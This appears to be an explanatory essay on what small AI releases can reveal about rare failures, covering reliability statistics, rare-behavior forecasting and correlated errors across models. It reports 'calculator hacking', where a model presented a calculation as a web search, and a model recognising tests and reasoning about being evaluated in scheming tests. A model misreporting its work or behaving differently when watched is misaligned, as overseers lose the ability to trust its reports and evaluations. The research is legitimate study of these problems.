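Companies often test a website change by showing the old and new versions to different users, which is called A/B testing. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a company with a limited number of users should run a few large tests or many small ones. The answer depends on how much of the total gain comes from rare, very large successes.

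The tail parameter α (unrelated to the α in the previous model) is lower when extreme results are more common. When tests are small, the value of testing an idea on n users grows roughly in proportion to n^((α − 1)/2), so dividing the users among several ideas raises the total value if α is below 3 and lowers it if α is above 3. With α = 2, dividing one test's users among four ideas doubles the total value, because 4 × (1/4)^½ = 2. With α = 5, it cuts the total to a quarter, because 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. This is because a small test can reveal a huge success but is too noisy to change anyone's mind about a slight improvement.

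An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), analyzed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and estimated α at between 1 and 2. Tests on Bing averaged about 20 million users, which the draft described as more than necessary. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, the research found that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

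This is weaker support for small releases than it may seem, because the model ignores whatever happens during the test. That is reasonable for Bing, where one week of results matters little next to years of later use, and where a bad idea does little harm because the company, like Taleb's cook, can discard it. If a single test can do severe and lasting harm, extreme outcomes become a reason to run fewer tests. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of such harm per test, the risk is about 0.1% over ten tests and 9.5% over a thousand. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results to very different settings.

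### Faults that many systems share

In the models so far, harm comes from the technology as a whole. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, look at many separate AI agents that all run on the same underlying model. These agents are programs that take actions such as moving money or changing code. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the paper presents their own views.

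They measure risk by the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In their main illustration, the agents' separate errors do 0.15 units of harm on average. A fault in the shared model occurs in 3% of cases and adds 1 unit per agent. Separate errors average out as the number of agents grows, but the shared fault still affects every agent at once, and it accounts for three of the worst five cases in every hundred. Average harm in the worst 5% therefore stays at 0.15 + 3/5 = 0.75 however many agents there are, while average harm across all cases is 0.18.

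Staging a rollout helps by reducing the share of agents exposed to the common fault. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of an update to the model behind a group of coding agents. If only a tenth of the agents receive the update at first, and harm falls in proportion, the figure for the worst cases drops from 0.75 to 0.21. Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real systems, so the model gives a reason to stage a rollout but does not show how much staging would help.

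The benefit of releasing an update in batches disappears once every agent has the update, unless someone has found the fault by then. While only a tenth of the agents have it, the other nine-tenths still share the old version and any faults it has.

For irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's live database, Nagaraj and Lee find that reviewing actions afterwards does not reduce the worst-case harm, but removing the agents' ability to take them or limiting how many agents have it does. These findings follow largely from their assumption that review cannot catch an irreversible action in time. They also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if they copy one another more under stress. Staging a model update would not help in that case.

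Two other recent models suggest that slowing down is useful only if people learn something in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world from the danger of taking the next step to a stronger one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) writes the risk of catastrophe at any moment as

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

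where F is ability, dF/dt is the pace of advance and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The functions h and k set the size of the two dangers. Halving the pace halves the danger from advancing at any moment but doubles how long it lasts, so if S stays the same, the total danger from advancing does too.

In the paper's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If making an advance all at once carries an 18% chance of catastrophe, making half of it now and the other half a year later reduces that to about 13%, not counting the danger from the intermediate model during that year.

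### The older argument over small steps

Political scientists argued about small steps long before these models existed. Charles Lindblom defended them in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He wrote that officials who make small changes to existing policy already know roughly what similar changes did, and don't need predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can also check the results of one step before taking the next, and can often correct a mistake quickly. OpenAI makes much the same case for iterative deployment.

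Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticized "trial without error", the demand that people prove something safe before they try it. If people must know the result before they act, they can't act at all, and existing hazards go on doing harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out this harm because the old technology in it is safe. If the old technology is a diagnostic method that misses cancers, waiting 40 years to replace it also kills people. Wildavsky's argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

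David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended favoring technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector's chance of getting stuck with a technology is the same whether adoption happened yesterday or 30 years ago, whereas Collingridge's dilemma implies that the chance grows with use. If so, each further stage of a release brings more evidence but leaves less freedom to act on it. Gans similarly argues that by the time harm from AI appears, the dominant design may be so far ahead that no practical alternative exists. He suggests that governments fund several designs early on.

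In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner described when small steps mislead. Some effects appear only above a threshold, so a smaller trial won't reveal them. For example, one bank's trading agents may be able to sell without moving the market, but the same agents at fifty banks could cause a crash. Thresholds can also hide benefits, since a trial of the telephone with one user would have shown none. Other effects are delayed, so officials may take several more steps before they see the results of the first. Goodin and Waldner concluded that people need some theory of how a policy works before they can interpret a small trial of it.

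Ian Lustick reached a similar view in 1980, in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*. He argued that the value of small steps depends on the setting, and that they work badly where consequences come in sudden jumps or after long delays. Both conditions also undermine the formal models. Gans's model relies on harm appearing within one period, Guerreiro and colleagues' model relies on it appearing among a few testers, and Acemoglu and Lensman's model relies on a year without visible harm being evidence of lower risk.

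| Assumption | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Adoption may be permanent, and time alone reveals harm | Slow adoption that speeds up later, with the least dangerous uses first |
| Adoption is reversible, and use reveals harm in proportion to the number of users | Fast, wide adoption unless harm is fairly likely |
| Adoption is permanent, and only use reveals harm | Partial adoption at moderate risk, none at high risk |
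| Adoption is reversible, and a few users reveal most of the harm | A small test, then approval or withdrawal |
| Rare successes bring most of the gains, and failed trials cost little | Many small experiments |
| One trial can do severe, lasting harm | Fewer trials, and limits on what the system can do |
| Many systems share a fault that people can find during a partial rollout | Staged rollout |
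| Harm appears only above a threshold or after a long delay | Analysis and firm limits before release, since small trials will look safe |

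## What a trouble-free small release proves about rare failures

Testing a system on a few users first is useful only if the harm shows up among them. Rare failures often don't show up, and the number of conversations in the trial limits what a trial with no failures can prove.

### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose that a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance that a trial of n conversations contains no failure at all is

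(1 − p)^n.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1 million. If the developer then opens the system to everyone, and people hold a billion conversations a day, the same failure will occur about 100 times a day.

In practice the developer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the clean trial. The usual method is to find the p that would give a clean trial only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A million conversations without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would cause almost 3,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million takes 30 million clean conversations. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars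 must cover before anyone can judge their safety.

These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, a million conversations provide only as much evidence as 100,000 perfectly monitored ones, and the limit rises to 3 in 100,000.

They also assume that conversations are independent, which is false when something about the user triggers the failure. Suppose one person in 100,000 uses the system in a way that sets off the failure every time. If 10,000 people hold 100 conversations each, the trial has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If a million people hold one conversation each, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. Both trials contain a million conversations, but the second samples a hundred times as many people.

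### What a clean record predicts about the next stage

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a developer deciding whether to expand a release also wants to know how long the clean record will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software in general. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer began with no idea of its failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

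t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. Applied to incremental release, the formula implies that a developer who doubles total use at each stage has an even chance of seeing the first failure at the next stage, no matter how many stages have passed without one. If the next stage brings nine times as much use as all the earlier ones together, the chance of getting through it without a failure is 10%. After a million conversations without a failure, the chance of a billion more without one is about 0.1%.

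A developer with good reasons to think the system is safe can expect better odds than these, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the trial. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the program will run that long.

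A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If an organization's last n products all met their target, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

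### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades, because a failure in flight-control software can kill everyone on board. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software directly. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of the program would take more than a million years, on average, to fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, and any estimate of the failure rate needs at least one failure.

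Finding and fixing faults along the way does not close the gap. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which testers repaired six programs fault by fault. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

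Progress slows because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

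Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repaired program has to run for a long time without trouble before people can be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the repair. This is a problem for developers who release, observe and correct, because each correction weakens the evidence they have already gathered. Designers in other kinds of engineering avoid this problem by changing one weak part at a time and testing the new part separately. That works less well for software, which can behave very differently on two almost identical inputs.

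The limits are less severe for a chatbot than for an aircraft. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion conversations without a failure, and a very popular product reaches that number in three days. But this means testing on the public, which is acceptable for a failure that people can survive and correct but not for a catastrophe.

Developers can also run large numbers of simulated conversations before release. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the grading program can detect wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it,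 rejecting the common reading of their work as setting a fixed numerical limit.

### When a few failures do most of the harm

So far every failure has counted the same. If some failures are far worse than others, a small trial can give a good estimate of how often things go wrong and a poor one of how much harm they do. Suppose that a system has three kinds of failure:

| Loss per failure | Frequency | Average loss per conversation | Chance of appearing in 100,000 conversations |
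|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 cents | Almost 100% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 cents | About 10% |
| $100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10 cents | About 0.01% |

The true average loss is 30 cents per conversation. But about nine trials in ten contain only $100 failures, so they measure a loss of about 10 cents. Most of the remaining trials contain a single $100,000 failure and measure about $1.10. Over many trials these errors would balance out, but a developer runs only one, and it will probably understate the harm by two-thirds.

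Suppose the developer now finds and fixes the cause of the $100 failures. Losses in the next trial will probably be zero, but the true average will have fallen only from 30 cents to 20. The fix also removes the frequent small failures that might have prompted a closer look.

The same thing happens when severity varies continuously. Let the chance that a failure is worse than s be s^(−α), for s of at least 1, so that a lower α means more extreme failures. After n failures, the share of average harm that comes from failures worse than any seen so far is typically about

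n^(−(α − 1)/α).

With α = 3, this share is 1% after a thousand failures, so the observed average is a reasonable guide. With α = 1.2, it is 32% after a thousand failures and still 10% after a million. A trial with only mild failures gives the developer little basis for estimating α, and therefore little idea of how much harm is missing from the average.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

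Developers can't wait for rare failures to appear, so researchers have tried to predict them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's safeguards) that fails in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts in real use.

Some rare failures occur because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. More sampling also changed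 which models looked safest. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than another model, but to more after about 1,000 tries each.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, used these small probabilities as an early warning. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest risk in a sample of requests rises in a regular way as the sample grows. If p is the probability of harm from the riskiest of n requests, then −log(−log p) should rise in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted this line to the ten riskiest test requests and extended it to predict the highest risk among a much larger number of requests.

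With 900 test requests and a simulated release of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of misuse cases. Across all combinations of sample size and model in that experiment, the share was 72%. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modeled all requests, not just the riskiest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to go ahead.

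Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, which is the gap between a trial of a million conversations and a billion conversations a day. But they tested the method at a much smaller scale, where they could check the answer, and they expect it to extend further. The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after release as in the test, although attackers adapt to each model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

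Another approach gets more information from each sample. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model, in which harmful answers were common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model with a less safe version of it in different proportions, measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, and extended the trend to the original small model. They could distinguish requests the model occasionally answered from those it never answered in 100,000 tries, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

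If a thirtyfold reduction in samples held everywhere, a million samples would be as informative as 30 million, enough to rule out the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. But both methods require researchers to name the harm in advance and have an automatic judge that recognizes it, so neither would find a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Pernice and Aranguri also tested only one model, and they warn that the trend they relied on may not hold in other settings.

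### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that can turn up unexpected failures. The company takes recent real conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders count how often the new replies contain misbehavior. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare the predicted rate of misbehavior with the observed rate.

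OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast of how often a behavior occurs was off by a factor of 1.5, which means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 for a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was closer to the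 actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate had changed substantially. Those substantial changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to remove. But an automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

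The method is much weaker for rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that threshold would occur almost 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest including extra conversations of the riskier kinds and then correcting for the bias this introduces, but this would not reveal failures that only a new ability makes possible.

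Outsiders have trouble checking such forecasts because, as OpenAI points out, labs usually cannot share private conversations with them. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that much error are still accurate enough to give independent evaluators a rough idea of the common misbehaviors.

### Why a small release may not resemble a large one

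All these calculations depend on the trial being a fair sample of later use. It may not be, because of who takes part, how closely people watch, how long the trial lasts, or how the model responds to being tested.

Early users are often unusual. A developer that starts with trusted partners leaves out most of the people who would try to misuse the system. Small differences in how people write can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program with one group of users and calculate how reliable it would be for another.

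Some evidence suggests that this problem is modest when a developer updates an existing product. Williams and colleagues estimated that, with a perfect simulated environment, the change in users' conversations from one GPT-5 model to the next would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. They caution that this doesn't extend to a model with very different tools or abilities. A pilot may also include too few systems to show how they affect one another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They still recommend raising exposure in stages, combined with simulations and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

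Pilots also tend to get closer human supervision than the full release. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from each decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

Here P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Suppose that an AI system makes a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 payments. If clerks in the pilot catch 95% of the mistakes, 5 payments in 100,000 do harm. If busier clerks later catch only 20%, 80 in 100,000 do harm, a sixteenfold rise with no change in the model. The framework is theoretical and assumes that automation does not affect how often the system fails, but it suggests that developers should count the mistakes that reviewers caught during the pilot as well as those that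 did harm.

Some harms take months to appear, and adding more users does not make them appear sooner. If the delay averages a year, and harm that has not yet appeared is equally likely to emerge at any moment, one month reveals about 8% of the eventual cases. Doctors also discover some side effects only after regulators have approved a drug. OpenAI's simulation has a related gap because it examines one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues say it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other. Their early attempts to simulate longer exchanges did not improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehavior that a grader can see in a single reply, not slow changes in the user.

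Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate runs of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The format, such as exam-style questions, often revealed that a record came from a test.

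In tests designed to reveal scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about 27% of cases, compared with about 0.02% in real use. A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, but Williams and colleagues also found that this kind of reasoning seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in such tests than in simulated deployments.

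A small public release has one clear advantage over laboratory testing, because real users' requests contain few signs of a test. A pilot with invented customers and sample data loses much of that advantage. If a model can tell a pilot from full deployment and acts differently in each, even a billion pilot conversations without a failure can't establish an upper limit on its failure rate after full deployment.

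## Experiments on shared errors and lost skills

A fault that goes undetected in a small trial does less harm after full release if it affects one organization at a time. For example, if a hospital's AI system gives bad advice, a doctor may catch the mistake, or the patient may get a second opinion at another hospital. These safeguards work only if the other hospital's system has different faults or the doctor can still do the job without AI.

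### When everyone uses the more accurate algorithm

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from an algorithm, which gives both firms the same list.

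Suppose three people apply and one of them is outstanding. A recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 17% and last 13%.

| Firms using the algorithm | Chance that one of the two firms hires her |
|---|---|
| Neither | 88% |
| One | 91.2% |
| Both | 87% |

With two recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other recruiter independently judges the two remaining applicants and prefers her 70% of the time, which adds 28 percentage points. With the algorithm, the first firm hires her 70% of the time, but the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which adds only 17 points.

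Neither firm has a reason to stop using the algorithm alone. If its rival uses it, a firm hires the outstanding applicant 43.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its own recruiter. But if both firms went back to their recruiters, each would hire her 44% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that several standard models of ranking errors can produce this result, where each firm does better by using the algorithm but both would do better without it. They compare it to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

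A staged rollout could easily miss this problem. In the example, a trial at one firm raises the chance that someone hires the best applicant. The loss appears only when the second firm joins, and no accident alerts anyone to it.

The loss is usually small in the cases Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out. In one it was about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off, and in the example above, ranking the best applicant last 11% of the time instead of 13% would be accurate enough.

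Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose for themselves, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon.) The proof assumes that no applicant has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second condition freely, the loss has no limit. They call the result "rather reassuring", although losing half the value would still be a large loss. Because the result concerns average quality, it is of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters.

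### How often models make the same mistake

Firms could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the developers' models are by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One set of results covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

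Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. More worryingly, better models agreed more. In the 71-model set, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger set, a shared company mattered slightly more than accuracy.

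A customer who buys models from two companies can even get nearly the same model twice. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

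(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, the simplest version of the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The study's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions do not seem to explain this, because similarity was only slightly higher on them. But the study covers only multiple-choice tests and does not establish why the models are converging.

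The same paper found that when nine models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A developer that relies on AI graders to find faults during a trial may therefore miss faults that the graders share with the model being tested.

Models also make similar mistakes when they forecast real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

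Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since all the questions had already been settled. But when Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which this seemed likely, the mean correlation rose slightly to 0.78. A bigger weakness is that a surprising event counts as an error for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The correlation therefore probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share. All three models are also old by now.

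### What ten copies are worth

Averaging many forecasts helps because separate errors partly cancel out. If N forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. This effective number follows from the earlier formula for errors that strike together.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied it to a simulated market in which AI agents bet on which of two answers is true. The errors of ten copies of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.696, which made the ten copies equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.696), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Between models from four different families, the correlation was 0.396, which gives about 2.2. The second figure is calculated from pairs of models, not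 measured in a market with ten different models.

| Correlation ρ | 3 systems | 10 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so extra copies soon add almost nothing. Begin and colleagues confirmed this with markets of 5 to 40 copies, which were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The margins of error overlap, so the markets were not clearly worse than the single copy, but they were no better.

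Part of the similarity comes from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage, and in a much larger version it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations. The increase is more convincing than the correlations themselves because the models answered the same kind of question before and after this stage.

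AI judges on a panel also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models gave only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### From shared mistakes to simultaneous accidents

None of these experiments recorded a real accident. Matching wrong answers can cause an accident only if the systems also encounter the same trigger at about the same time, and if their combined harm is worse than the separate harms would have been.

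A test gives every model the same question, but real users ask different ones. Suppose a model used in a hundred hospitals confuses two drug names. The hospitals will make the mistake on different days, as patients with those prescriptions arrive, so the first to notice can warn the others. Sharing a model is partly an advantage here, because once one hospital finds the error, a single repair fixes it for all of them. Trading agents are more dangerous in this respect because they all see the same prices at once and may all sell together.

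*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied trading agents in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. Real markets could dampen or amplify the effect, according to the paper. Still, the simulation resembles a real accident more closely than a test score does, because each agent's actions change the conditions the others face.

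Shared failures can also happen more slowly, as in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random and independently. But the firms were all filling the same job, and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so part of that 20% reflects correct decisions.

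The correlation between pairs of models is also a poor guide to how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors. All three are wrong together a quarter of the time if the number of wrong models is always one or three, but never if it is always zero or two.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the difference with 67 models and 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but Chen found a similar gap in programming problems.

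The question format mattered even more. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model failed on the same 10, or 12.7%. With four options, some model will often guess the right answer. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may miss cases where every model fails.

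Correlations between AI failures can change in unusual conditions, like the market correlations that Taleb described. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that AI-written programs failed together more consistently on hard inputs, such as the largest values allowed.

### Ways to make failures less alike

An old remedy is to have several programs do the same job and use the majority's answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected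 if failures were independent.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. But many programs contained the same geometry mistake, and voting cannot remove a mistake that the majority makes. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

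Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

Combining models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept one is

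p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but improving each model so that it accepts only 15% of false claims lowers it more, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Selecting models for their diversity may not do much better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*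 (2026), groups chosen this way gave identical wrong answers slightly less often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Small changes in how people use a model can help too. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies to play different roles, such as a skeptic or a subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That raised the effective number only from about 1.6 to 2.1.

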